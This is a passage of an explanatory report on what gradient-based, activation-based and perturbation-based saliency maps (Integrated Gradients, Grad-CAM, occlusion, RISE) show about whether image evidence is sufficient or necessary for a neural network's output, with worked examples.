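# What gradient and activation saliency maps can and cannot show about the evidence a model relies on

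## What it means for evidence to be sufficient

A saliency map gives each part of a neural network's input an importance score for one of the network's outputs. Researchers mostly draw these maps for image classifiers, which take in a grid of pixel values and return a score for each class on a fixed list. The maps usually have warm colours over the pixels with high importance scores.

Suppose a classifier labels a photograph "dog" and the saliency map highlights the dog's face. Saying that the network relied on the face could mean three different things. The "dog" score has *local sensitivity* to the face if slight changes to the face change the score. The face is *sufficient* if the score stays high when the network receives only the face, and *necessary* if the score collapses when someone hides the face and leaves the rest of the photograph unchanged.

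In *Interpreting Interpretations*, Wang, Mardziel and colleagues (2020) took the maps that did best on tests of sufficiency and necessity for one photograph of an English springer. They concluded that the dog's head was sufficient for the label and its body was necessary. Read strictly, these conclusions are hard to reconcile, because if the head is sufficient, the score should stay high when the body is hidden. But the tests measure sufficiency and necessity by degree. The necessity test measures how fast the score drops as pixels are removed in order of importance, while the sufficiency test measures how fast it rises as pixels are added back to an empty image. Different pixels can rank highest on the two tests. Both terms therefore need exact definitions.

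### Target scores, gradients and masked inputs

The *target score*, f(x), is the single output number we want to explain for an input x. For a classifier, it may be the probability of "dog". For a language model that answers questions about pictures, it may be the probability of one answer token (a word or piece of a word).

The *gradient* of the target score lists, for each number in the input, the rate at which the score changes when that number changes very slightly and the others stay fixed. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, turned these slopes into a map. They computed the slopes in a single backward pass through the network, dropped the signs, kept the largest of the three colour-channel values at each pixel, and arranged the results as an image. They reasoned that the network behaves roughly like a linear function close to the given image,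 with the slopes as its weights. A pixel with a large slope then needs little change to affect the class score a lot, and they expected such pixels to lie on the object. The gradient measures this local sensitivity directly, but any claim about sufficiency or necessity requires a further inference.

That further step involves hiding things, and a network has no setting for "nothing here". It accepts only complete inputs, so hiding a part means putting something else in its place. The *baseline* is that stand-in: a black image, a blurred copy of the photograph, or for text a row of zeros where the numbers encoding a word would stand. Given a set S of parts, the *masked input* x_S keeps the original content inside S and has baseline content everywhere else. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*, write it as

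x_S = m(S) ⊙ x + (1 − m(S)) ⊙ x_0

where x_0 is the baseline, m(S) equals 1 inside S and 0 outside, and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. With U for the set of all parts and a target score scaled to run from 0 to 1, they then define

- sufficiency: Suff(S) = f(x_S)
- necessity: Necc(S) = 1 − f(x_{U∖S})

Sufficiency near 1 means that the parts in S preserve the score when everything else is removed. Necessity near 1 means that removing S lowers the score substantially, even when everything else is kept.

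Other papers measure sufficiency and necessity as gaps between scores. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) calls a set of features sufficient if keeping only that set leaves the average score within a small tolerance of the original. It calls a set necessary if hiding it brings the average score within that tolerance of the model's output when it receives none of the input, so a partial drop is not enough. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) uses a sufficiency metric on which lower is better, because it measures how far the score falls when only the top-ranked features remain. It also uses the term "sensitivity" for the effect of omitting those features. This report calls that effect necessity, and it is unrelated to gradients.

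A small region of an image can be sufficient for a classification without being necessary. Dabkowski and Gal (2017), in *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, look for the smallest region that alone allows a confident classification, and separately for the smallest region whose removal prevents one. In their photograph of seals, the first region contains only part of one seal's face and some whiskers. A person would struggle to recognise it, yet the classifier gives "seal" more than 90% confidence. The second region is much larger because it has to cover all the evidence for seals.

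Even careful work can use "sufficient" loosely. *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation* (Fong and Vedaldi, 2017) distinguishes a "deletion game", which finds the smallest region whose removal sharply lowers the score, from a "preservation game", which finds the smallest region that keeps the score high. It then calls the face of a Pekinese dog "minimally sufficient", based on masks from the deletion game, with blur as the replacement. Those masks show that the rest of the picture is not enough to support the label once the face is blurred. Testing whether the face alone is enough requires a separate run.

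### A model small enough to check by hand

Suppose a model with two inputs computes f = 10·x1 + x2, and the baseline is zero for both. At x1 = 0.01 and x2 = 1, the target score is 0.1 + 1.0 = 1.1.

| Input | Value | Gradient | Score with only this input kept | Score with only this input removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 0.01 | 10 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| x2 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |

The gradient ranks x1 above x2 by ten to one, yet keeping only x2 preserves 1.0 of the total score of 1.1, while keeping only x1 preserves 0.1. The gradient is correct, since changing x1 by 0.001 moves the score ten times as far as changing x2 by the same amount. But x1 is so close to its baseline that removing it barely changes the score. Dividing by 1.1 to put the score on a scale from 0 to 1 gives x2 a sufficiency and a necessity of about 0.91 each, and x1 about 0.09 each. The two measures agree here only because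 the contributions add up and the baseline score is zero.

Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) make the same point with an investment example in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*. One investment returns 1.05 times the sum put in, and another returns 10 times. The gradient is larger for the second, so an investor with a spare dollar should choose it. But if the investor put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the first accounts for $105,000 of the final capital and the second for $10,000. The paper calls the gradient a local attribution and each investment's contribution to the final capital a global one. A global attribution is measured relative to a baseline and still concerns a single input.

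Simonyan and colleagues also started from a linear model, and took the size of each weight as the importance of its pixel. Fong and Vedaldi object that a linear model's weights are the same for every image, so a map of them shows nothing specific to any one image. In the two-input model, the gradient is (10, 1) everywhere, including at inputs where x1 is zero and contributes nothing.

Multiplying each slope by the input's value easily corrects this, giving 0.1 and 1.0, the scores that remain when each input is kept alone. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) treats this product as a measure of contribution, with zero as its implicit baseline. Integrated Gradients refines the idea by averaging slopes along a path from baseline to input. The correction is exact in a linear model, but this is no longer guaranteed once a network contains redundancy or interaction between features.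 Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026), in *What Pixels Are Enough?*, call sensitivity and sufficiency "fundamentally different concepts" for this sort of reason. A pixel with a steep slope may carry information that other pixels repeat, and pixels with shallow slopes may still be needed to preserve the output.

### Sufficient against which replacements?

The whole input is always sufficient, so the interest is in small sets. Whether a small set is sufficient depends on what replaces the rest of the input. *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (Bassan, Eliav and Gur, 2025) sorts the definitions in use into three kinds.

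- **Baseline sufficiency:** the prediction survives one chosen replacement for everything outside S.
- **Probabilistic sufficiency:** the prediction survives with high probability when the replacement comes at random from a stated distribution.
- **Robust sufficiency:** the prediction survives every permitted replacement, for instance every one that keeps the input within a set distance of the original.

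The two-input model shows how these tests can give different results. Suppose a program returns "yes" whenever f is at least 0.5, and x2 stays at 1 while x1 varies. Replacing x1 with zero gives a score of 1.0, so x2 passes the baseline test. If x1 is instead drawn uniformly from −0.09 to 0.11, which is its original value plus or minus 0.1, the answer stays "yes" in 80% of draws. The robust test requires a "yes" for every value in that range, and x2 fails it because the steep slope on x1 lowers the score to 0.1 at x1 = −0.09. That slope doesn't affect the baseline test. If the permitted range shrinks to 0.05 either side, the score never falls below 0.6 and x2 passes the robust test. A claim of sufficiency is therefore incomplete unless it states its replacement rule, even when the rule is as strict as "every permitted value".

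How strict a definition of sufficiency to use depends on the application. Bassan and colleagues think a single baseline is reasonable when it has a clear meaning, such as the mask token used in training some language models to stand for a missing word. They reserve robust sufficiency for cases such as safety-critical systems, where even one counterexample matters. Probabilistic sufficiency falls between the two. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) states that it becomes the strict, non-probabilistic definition when the required probability is 1.

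All three of these definitions concern the predicted label, the class with the highest score, whereas Gu and colleagues' measure concerns the score itself. Among a thousand classes, the probability of "dog" can drop from 0.99 to 0.40 and still be the highest, so a set may count as sufficient for the label even though the class has lost more than half of its probability.

A sufficient set can stop being sufficient when more of the original image is added to it. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (2025) gives an example in which a set of pixels is enough for the label "ladybug", as is the whole image, but adding 20 more original pixels to the set changes the label to a young newt. This cannot happen to a robustly sufficient set, provided the original content is among the permitted replacements. Testing against one fixed baseline does not rule it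 out, so showing that a dog's face is enough against a black background does not show that the face plus half the lawn is enough.

### What an auditor would get wrong

These distinctions matter most to someone checking whether a model has learned the right thing. Wang and colleagues imagine an analyst who worries that a stop sign detector relies on the pole holding up the sign. If the pole is necessary, the detector will miss signs that hang from a wall, and if it is sufficient, the detector will report stop signs where there are only poles. They judge the missed signs more dangerous, and advise the analyst to favour methods that do well on necessity. A map that highlights the pole doesn't show which fault the detector has, or whether it has either, since the score might only be sensitive to small changes there.

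Dabkowski and Gal raise a similar worry about polar bears. If no other class in the training data contains snow, a classifier can reach perfect accuracy on polar bears by detecting snow and ignoring the animal. To confirm this, an auditor would want to know whether the snow alone produces "polar bear" and whether the bear without snow fails to. High accuracy on ordinary test photographs does not answer either question.

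Fong and Vedaldi studied a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For an image labelled "chocolate sauce", their method highlighted a spoon rather than the jar of sauce. They then hid each object by hand, and hiding the spoon lowered the score more. They tentatively suggested that ImageNet's chocolate-sauce photographs show more spoons than jars, and the ones they checked seemed to support this. This is good evidence that the network relies on the spoon in that picture. An auditor worried that the network would label any picture with a spoon "chocolate sauce" needs the opposite experiment, which keeps the spoon and removes everything else.

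Researchers disagree about how far a saliency map can show by itself that evidence is sufficient. Some think a well-built gradient or activation map (Grad-CAM is the best-known activation map) already identifies the evidence, and computing one takes only a few passes through the network. Others treat the map as a guess until someone has hidden and restored parts of the input in the order it gives and recorded the target score. A third group searches directly for a small set of parts that preserves the output, without scoring each part first. A fourth group applies the strictest standard, accepting a set as sufficient only when a mathematical proof covers every replacement that the definition permits.

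## The case for reading gradient and activation maps

Proponents of gradient and activation maps argue that the network already contains the information needed to identify its evidence. Its derivatives show how the target score responds to each part of the input, and its internal features show which visual patterns it has detected and where. Extracting both takes one backward pass, or a few hundred for the more careful methods. The network also doesn't have to process images with parts removed, which may be unlike anything in its training data. Some of these maps come with theorems about how they divide up the score, so their defenders can avoid relying on experiments that are hard to interpret.

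### A gradient can be zero where the evidence is strong

Simonyan and colleagues had some practical success using the plain gradient in the localisation task of the 2013 ImageNet challenge, in which entrants had to name the object in a photograph and draw a box around it. Their network had learned only from class labels. Because the saliency map might pick out only the most distinctive part of an object, they used colour to find the rest. They treated the 5% of pixels with the highest saliency as samples of the object's colours and the lowest 30% as samples of the background, and a segmentation program then extended the object to pixels of similar colour. With five guesses per image, the method failed on 46.4% of the test images, against 29.9% for the winning entry, which had learned from boxes.

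The plain gradient runs into trouble when the network's output has levelled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, show this with a network that has a single input:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

ReLU, the rectified linear unit, leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. The function therefore rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and stays at 1 after that. Moving x from a baseline of 0 to 2 raises the target score from 0 to 1, and because x is the only input, it accounts for the whole increase. But the slope at x = 2 is zero, so the gradient map gives x an importance of zero. Multiplying the slope by the input's value, which fixed the two-input linear model, doesn't help here, because 2 × 0 = 0.

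This effect is called saturation. The paper rules it out with the *Sensitivity axiom*, which requires a feature to get a non-zero score if the input and the baseline differ only in that feature and their predictions differ. The name is unfortunate, because the gradient violates the axiom by correctly measuring local sensitivity. At x = 2, the gradient is zero because a small change in x doesn't affect the output.

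### Adding up slopes along a path

Integrated Gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues propose, measures the slope at every point on the way from the baseline to the input. Write x′ for the baseline. The straight path between the two is x′ + α(x − x′), where α runs from 0 to 1. With a black baseline, this amounts to a photograph slowly brightening from black. The method averages the slope for each input i over the whole path and multiplies the average by the distance that input i has travelled:

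IG_i(x) = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x_i (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

In the saturated example, the slope is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second half. The average slope is 0.5 and the distance is 2, so the importance score is 0.5 × 2 = 1, which equals the full change in the target score.

The Integrated Gradients scores must sum to f(x) − f(x′), a property called *completeness*. When α increases by a tiny amount, each input moves a little, and the target score changes by the sum of each input's slope times its movement. Adding up these changes over the whole path gives f(x) − f(x′), and adding them up separately for each input gives the Integrated Gradients scores. Completeness also ensures that the method satisfies the Sensitivity axiom. If only one input differs from the baseline, the factor (x_i − x′_i) makes every other score zero, so the input that differs receives the entire change.

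A computer approximates the integral with a sum over m evenly spaced points. In the example, 5 points give a score of 0.8 and 25 points give 0.96. By completeness, the scores should add up to f(x) − f(x′), so users can check the sum against this difference and add points if the two disagree. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 gradient calls usually brought the sum within 5%, although they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation system.

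The user still has to choose a baseline. The paper recommends one that has a target score near zero and contains no signal of its own, such as a black image. A near-zero score isn't enough by itself. Someone could make tiny, deliberate changes to a photograph of a microscope until its "elephant" score was zero, but with that photograph as the baseline, the map for an elephant picture would partly reflect artifacts of the altered photograph.

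Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022) point out in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* that with a black baseline, black pixels always score zero because they are the same as the baseline. This happens even when the pixels are part of a blackbird whose colour helps the network recognise it. Researchers have tried averaging the results for a black and a white baseline, or using a sample of training images as baselines.

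### What the uniqueness theorems establish

Completeness and the Sensitivity axiom leave many possible methods, so Sundararajan and colleagues add further requirements.

- **Implementation invariance:** two networks that give the same output for every input get the same importance scores, whatever their internal wiring.
- **Dummy:** an input that never affects the output gets a score of zero.
- **Linearity:** if a model is a weighted sum of two others, its scores are the same weighted sum of theirs.
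- **Symmetry:** if two inputs play interchangeable roles in the function and have equal values, both in the input and in the baseline, they get equal scores.

Several earlier methods fail one of these tests. Guided backpropagation, which passes only positive signals backwards through the network, violates the Sensitivity axiom for much the same reason as the plain gradient. DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation avoid saturation by replacing slopes with finite steps, but the chain rule doesn't hold for such steps, so their scores can differ between two networks that compute the same function.

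The paper then defines a *path method* as any method that adds up slopes along some path from baseline to input, and states that only path methods satisfy completeness, linearity, dummy and implementation invariance. It takes this result from economics, where economists use the same mathematics to divide the cost of a shared project among its users.

Lundstrom and colleagues show that the economic result doesn't carry over to neural networks. In the economic setting, more demand never lowers the total cost and nobody pays a negative share. A neural network's score can fall when an input increases, so importance scores must be allowed to be negative, which admits methods that the economic theorem excludes. The theorem covers only *monotone* paths, on which no input reverses direction, and averages over such paths.

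Without that restriction, an input can get a negative score even if raising it never lowers the function's value. An example is f = x1 · x2, with both inputs going from 0 to 1. The path travels once around the edge of the unit square, starting along the bottom, and then goes along the bottom again and up the right-hand side to (1, 1). On the top edge, x1 falls from 1 to 0 while x2 is 1, which lowers x1's score by 1. The bottom edge adds nothing to x1's score because x2 is 0 there. x2's score rises by 1 each time the path climbs the right-hand side. The final scores are −1 for x1 and 2 for x2. They add up to 1, as completeness requires, and the method satisfies the other three axioms too.

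Lundstrom and colleagues repair the claim by adding an axiom that scores cannot be negative when the function never decreases between baseline and input. The methods that satisfy this axiom along with completeness, linearity and dummy are exactly the monotone path methods and their weighted averages. For networks with ReLUs, the result requires some technical conditions.

That is still a large family. Lundstrom and colleagues credit Lerma and Lucas (2021) with finding single-path methods other than the straight path that satisfy all the original axioms, contrary to Sundararajan and colleagues, who argued that symmetry singles out the straight path. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) shows that Integrated Gradients is the only monotone path method that satisfies both symmetry and affine scale invariance, which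 requires scores to stay the same when an input changes units, say from Celsius to Fahrenheit. The paper also gives three characterisations based on other sets of axioms.

The repaired theorems are sound, and they determine how to divide f(x) − f(x′) among the inputs once someone has accepted the axioms and picked a baseline. But sufficiency depends on the score the model would give to a partial input, and none of the axioms refers to that score.

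### Two ways to share the credit for a minimum

Sundararajan and colleagues give an example where the choice of method matters a great deal. Let the target score be f = min(x1, x2), the smaller of two numbers. The score rises from 0 at the baseline (0, 0) to 1 at the input (1, 3).

Along the straight path, the inputs are α and 3α, so x1 is always smaller. The slope is 1 for x1 and 0 for x2 throughout, so Integrated Gradients gives x1 a score of 1 and x2 a score of 0.

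The main alternative is the Shapley value from game theory, which is each input's average effect when the inputs are switched from baseline to actual value one at a time, taken over every possible order. If x1 switches first, the minimum stays at 0 until x2 switches and raises it to 1, so x2 gets the credit. In the opposite order x1 gets it, so each input averages 0.5.

Both answers are complete, and the paper calls the preference for either somewhat subjective. Giving x1 all the credit is defensible because x1 is the bottleneck, and x2 could drop from 3 to 1 without changing the result. But x1 produces none of the score by itself, since keeping x1 and resetting x2 to its baseline gives min(1, 0) = 0. An equal split at least shows that the model needs both inputs, although a model that averaged two equal inputs would get the same split.

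Sundararajan and colleagues also have practical objections to Shapley values. An image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 inputs, which gives far too many possible orders to try them all, and even a single order takes 10,000 runs of the network. They also suspect that mixing real pixels with baseline pixels in each run could distort the scores, because some of the mixtures may be very unlike anything in the training data.

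### Why its authors preferred axioms to experiments

The same worry about unnatural images led Sundararajan and colleagues to distrust experiments as a way of judging maps. Samek and colleagues had proposed in 2015 to randomly change the pixels that a map ranks highest and measure how far the target score falls. If the map is good, the score should fall a lot. Sundararajan and colleagues objected that the score might fall only because the altered image is unlike any the network was trained on. They worried less about this with linear models, which are too simple for a missing feature to set off strange interactions.

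They also considered checking whether the map's scores lie inside a box that a person has drawn around the object. That test marks down a correct map when the model uses context outside the box. In one of their examples, Integrated Gradients highlights the leaf under a cabbage butterfly, and the leaf may well have contributed to the label. They say they couldn't think of an experiment that would distinguish between flaws in the altered images, the model and the map. Axioms at least eliminate the last of these, because a proof doesn't depend on any particular dataset or network.

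The argument is a good objection to careless masking tests, but it doesn't show that the axioms are the right ones. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, also favour comparing methods by their axioms, and they conclude that choosing a method means choosing which axioms to keep. They hold that every method makes assumptions and that a map means little unless its baseline and path are stated. The objection to unnatural images also applies to some extent to Integrated Gradients, because its path runs through nearly black photographs. Lundstrom and colleagues cite critics who consider plain black or plain white images to be outside the training distribution.

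Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, think the axioms are too restrictive. They prove that for smooth models, any method with completeness, linearity and the dummy property gives the gradient multiplied by (x − x′), plus a remainder. If the method also responds steadily to small changes in the model, the remainder has an upper limit that grows with the number of inputs and with how sharply the model curves. They infer that such methods behave much like gradient times input and may share its problems. That inference is weaker for images, because a 224 by 224 pixel colour photograph has 150,528 input values and the limit leaves room for large differences. In a smoothed version of the saturated example, the gradient at x = 2 is practically zero and the remainder makes up almost the whole score.

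Integrated Gradients has also proved useful in debugging. Sundararajan and colleagues applied it to a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a target such as a protein. Several atoms in one molecule received identical scores despite having different neighbours, so they inspected the architecture and found that the network wasn't fully combining information about atoms with information about pairs of atoms. In a model that sorts questions by type, the scores suggested that the word "charles" had become a trigger for yes/no questions. This fault is also plausible, and replacing the name would have been an easy way to check it.

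### Maps from the network's own features

Activation maps are computed from layers deep inside the network. A convolutional network slides many small pattern detectors across an image, and each one produces a *feature map*, a grid of numbers that are high wherever its pattern occurs. Detectors in the last convolutional layer respond to complex patterns such as parts of objects, and their feature maps still show where those patterns occur.

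Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, use networks that sum each feature map over all positions and then compute each class score as a weighted sum of the totals. (Many networks take the mean instead, which changes only the scale.) Write A^k_ij for the value of feature map k at position (i, j), and w_k^c for its weight in the score of class c. Reversing the order of the two sums gives a score for each position:

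M_c(i, j) = Σ_k w_k^c A^k_ij

This grid is the class activation map, or CAM. Its values add up exactly to the class score before the softmax, the step that turns scores into probabilities. Enlarging the grid to the size of the photograph produces the heatmap.

However, CAM requires this particular ending. Most classifiers of the time ended with fully connected layers, which mix all positions together, so Zhou and colleagues had to remove those layers and retrain, which usually lowered classification accuracy by one or two percentage points. Their best network located objects with a top-5 error of 37.1% on the 2014 ImageNet test set without training on bounding boxes, compared with 34.2% for AlexNet, an older network that did train on them.

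Grad-CAM removes the restriction. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, obtain the weights from gradients, so the method works on an existing network without retraining. They start from the class score y^c before the softmax and compute its slope with respect to every value in every feature map. Averaging those slopes over the Z positions of feature map k gives one weight for that map:

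α_k^c = (1/Z) Σ_i Σ_j ∂y^c/∂A^k_ij

The heatmap is then the weighted sum of the feature maps, with negative values set to zero:

L^c = ReLU(Σ_k α_k^c A^k)

For the networks in the paper, this is typically a 14-by-14 grid, which is enlarged to the size of the image by interpolation. If the network has the final layers that CAM requires, the slope is the same at every position of a feature map and proportional to w_k^c. The average slope is then the CAM weight times a constant. Rescaling the map for display removes the constant, so Grad-CAM gives the same map as CAM with its negative values removed.

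The final ReLU removes evidence against the class from the map. Suppose the weighted sums at three positions are 4, −1 and −2. In a CAM network these add up to a class score of 1, but after the ReLU the map shows 4, 0 and 0. Selvaraju and colleagues keep the ReLU because they want only evidence in favour of the class, and because top-1 localisation error rose from 59.65% to 74.98% when they left it out.

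The target score can also come from models other than image classifiers. Selvaraju and colleagues asked a model that answers questions about pictures what colour a fire hydrant was. The map for the answer "red" covered the red lower part, the map for "yellow" covered the yellow cap, and the map for "yellow and red" covered the whole hydrant.

### The evidence for Grad-CAM

The largest test measures localisation. For each ImageNet photograph, Selvaraju and colleagues kept the parts of the map above 15% of its maximum and drew a box around the largest connected piece. They compared Grad-CAM with the plain gradient, CAM and c-MWP, an earlier method that traces a class backwards through the network. All four methods used versions of VGG-16, a standard image classifier.

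| Method | Top-1 localisation error | Top-5 localisation error | Top-1 classification error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 61.12% | 51.46% | 30.38% |
| c-MWP | 70.92% | 63.04% | 30.38% |
| Grad-CAM | 56.51% | 46.41% | 30.38% |
| CAM (retrained network) | 57.20% | 45.14% | 33.40% |

Grad-CAM clearly beats the plain gradient and roughly ties with CAM, while keeping the better classifier. It also beat c-MWP, 70.58% to 60.30%, at a pointing game in which the map's hottest spot must fall on the named object and the method may reject classes that aren't in the picture. Maps do well on these tests when they highlight the place where a person sees the object. If a classifier detects polar bears by the snow around them, a faithful map should highlight the snow, so it would fail both tests.

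Two user studies tested Guided Grad-CAM, a variant that multiplies the Grad-CAM map by guided backpropagation to get finer detail. In the first, 43 online workers saw visualisations of photographs that contained two kinds of object and chose which of the two each visualisation depicted. They were right 61.23% of the time with Guided Grad-CAM and 44.44% with guided backpropagation alone, so the task remained hard even with the better method. In the second, 54 workers compared visualisations from VGG-16 and from AlexNet, a less accurate network, on images that both labelled correctly. On a scale from −2 to 2, where positive numbers favoured VGG-16, the average rating was 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM and 1.00 with guided backpropagation. People could thus recognise the better network from its maps. They may have done so because its maps looked tidier, in which case the result would be little evidence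 that the maps showed what the network relied on.

Selvaraju and colleagues measured faithfulness to the model using occlusion, the procedure that saliency maps are supposed to make unnecessary. They covered patches of an image one at a time and recorded how the class score changed. Across 2,510 images, the rank correlation with these occlusion maps was 0.254 for Grad-CAM, 0.208 for CAM and 0.168 for guided backpropagation, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation. Selvaraju and colleagues conclude that Grad-CAM is more faithful than existing methods, and the ordering supports this. But 0.254 is weak agreement, and covering one patch at a time tests roughly whether a patch is necessary for the score, not whether it is sufficient.

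The Grad-CAM paper's best practical case is a classifier trained to distinguish doctors from nurses using 250 image-search results for each. It reached only 82% accuracy on a more balanced test set. Grad-CAM highlighted faces and hairstyles, which suggested that the model had learned a gender stereotype. Consistent with this, 78% of the doctors in the training images were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After the researchers added female doctors and male nurses, keeping the number of images per class the same, accuracy rose to 90%. The maps gave a very useful hint about the model's bias, and the retraining independently supported it.

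In another experiment, the researchers altered a photograph of a cat and a dog, imperceptibly to a person, until the network gave "airliner" a probability above 99.99%. Grad-CAM maps for "tiger cat" and "boxer" still located the two animals, which the paper presents as robustness to adversarial noise. Yet the network gave "tiger cat" a probability of about 6.5 × 10⁻¹⁷. Grad-CAM can evidently produce a clear, well-placed map for a class even when the network, given the entire image, rejects that class almost completely.

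### Later variants

Grad-CAM uses plain gradients of the output with respect to the feature maps, so it can saturate just as the plain gradient map can. *Expected Grad-CAM* (Buono, Mashhadi and colleagues, 2024) addresses this by integrating gradients from many baselines, sampled from a reference dataset, and smoothing the result.

Grad-CAM++ changes Grad-CAM's averaging step by giving more weight to some positions of a feature map than to others and using only positive gradients. This helps when a picture contains several objects of the same class. Score-CAM doesn't use gradients. It enlarges each feature map, uses it as a mask over the photograph, and weights the map by the class score that the masked photograph receives. This is slower, and it loses one of the main advantages of reading maps, because the network has to process partly hidden images.

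### How people use the maps now

Pathology is a useful example of current practice because its images are enormous and its mistakes are serious. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology*, Innani, You and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 100 studies and matched methods to the questions clinicians ask. On where a model focused, they recommend CAM and Grad-CAM, among others, as a quick check that it is responding to tumour tissue and not to pen marks or folds in the sample. On how much each feature contributed, they recommend methods including Integrated Gradients, provided that researchers report the baseline and the integration steps.

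The argument that these maps take little computation is weaker for slides with billions of pixels. Integrated Gradients can take hours on a single slide, and Innani and colleagues say this leads most researchers to use Grad-CAM and similar overlays, which they regard as fast but less exact. They are also firm that neither method establishes that a region influences the output, which they say requires perturbation tests. They advise researchers to publish at least one gradient-based and one perturbation-based map together and to describe any disagreement between them.

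The inventors of these methods describe their maps in strong terms. Zhou and colleagues write that CAM shows "the discriminative image regions used by the CNN to identify that category". Selvaraju and colleagues refer to regions important for a prediction, and Sundararajan and colleagues to pixels responsible for a label. None of these descriptions means that the highlighted pixels alone would produce the same output. Whether they would depends on how input features interact, and Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge in their conclusion that they haven't addressed these interactions or the logic the network applies to the features.

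## The case for testing a map by hiding and restoring parts of the input

Anyone who says that a dog's face is enough for the label "dog" is predicting that the classifier would give that label if it received only the face. The direct way to check this is to run the classifier on an image that shows only the face. Gu and colleagues argue on these grounds that researchers should change the image and measure how the model responds, rather than rely on a plausible heatmap alone.

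Running the model again also avoids a problem that Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2026) describe in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*. Judging an explanation seems to require knowing how the model behaves, but people want explanations because they don't know this. Anyone can hide or restore parts of the input and see whether the score changes, without knowing beforehand how the model behaves.

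### Maps made by hiding things

The simplest method is occlusion, which Zeiler and Fergus introduced in 2014. The user covers one patch of the image, runs the network, records how far the target score falls, and moves the cover to the next patch. The patches that lower the score most when covered get the highest importance scores. *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods* uses a 10-by-10-pixel window that moves 10 pixels at a time, so a 224-by-224-pixel image takes roughly 500 runs.

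Occlusion can miss evidence that appears twice. Suppose a cat detector returns 1 if it sees at least one of the cat's eyes and 0 otherwise. Covering either eye alone changes nothing because the other is still visible. Occlusion therefore gives both eyes a score of zero, although either one is enough for the detector to return 1.

A method that chooses a mask for the whole image at once can cover both eyes together. Fong and Vedaldi's 2017 method gives each position a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the original to keep, and replaces the rest with, for instance, blur. Gradient descent adjusts these numbers to lower the target score, with a penalty on the area hidden. A heavier penalty gives a smaller region but also a smaller fall in the score, so the user has to choose the balance. Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi dealt with this in 2019 by fixing the area in advance. The user can,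 for example, search for the smooth mask covering 5% of the image that has the greatest effect on the score. Both methods need the network's gradients, and gradient descent can settle on a mask that small changes can't improve, even when a very different mask would do better.

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko need only the model's outputs. Their method, *RISE* (2018), is short for Randomized Input Sampling for Explanation, and it works as follows:

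1. Draw a coarse grid and decide at random, for each cell, whether to keep or hide it.
2. Enlarge the grid to the size of the image, which softens its edges, and shift it by a small random amount.
3. Multiply the image by this mask, run the model and record the target score.
4. Repeat this thousands of times, then average all the masks, giving each one a weight equal to its score.

With N masks M_1 to M_N, the map is

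S(x) = (1/N) Σ_i f(x ⊙ M_i) · M_i

*Explaining by Removing* (2020) interprets a pixel's importance in this formula as the model's average score over the masks that keep that pixel, if we ignore the masks' soft edges and divide by how often they keep it. In the cat example, with masks that keep each part half the time, each eye gets 1 because the score is always 1 when that eye is visible. The tail gets 0.75 because three-quarters of the masks that keep it also keep at least one eye. RISE therefore ranks the eyes first, whereas occlusion missed them. But the tail gets 0.75 even though the model ignores it, so the order of the scores is more informative than their size.

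The random sampling also leaves noise in the maps, especially when objects vary in size, according to the RISE paper. More masks reduce the noise but require more runs. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) uses 4,000 masks on an 8-by-8 grid and treats RISE as a control. If a method that uses the network's internals does no better than RISE, using them has not made the map more faithful.

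### Replaying a map

The same kind of experiment can evaluate any map, including those from Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients. The user ranks the parts of the input by importance score, then removes or restores them in that order while recording the target score. The test by Samek and colleagues, which Sundararajan and colleagues distrusted, was an early version that only removed parts. RISE made it standard to use two tests, one that removes parts and one that restores them. The RISE paper warns that a map can locate an object accurately without reflecting the causal processes in the network, so the localisation tests that favoured Grad-CAM can't replace removal and restoration tests.

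Petsiuk and colleagues give an algorithm for the deletion test in the supplementary material for *RISE*. It sets pixels to zero in batches, starting with the top-ranked ones, and runs the model after each batch until every pixel is zero. The deletion score is the area under the curve of the target score against the fraction of pixels removed. A low area is good because it means the score fell early. The insertion test starts from an image with no original content and restores the top-ranked pixels first, so a high area is good. *Towards Fine-Grained Interpretability* (2025) replaces 1.8% of the pixels at each step with pixels from a heavily blurred copy, which takes about 56 steps per image, and starts its insertion test from the blurred copy.

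An image with four regions, A to D, is small enough to work through by hand. Suppose two maps rank the regions differently, and restoring the regions in each order gives these target scores:

| Order of restoring | None | One region | Two | Three | All four | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 0 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 1.0 | 0.7625 |
| D, C, A, B | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.425 |

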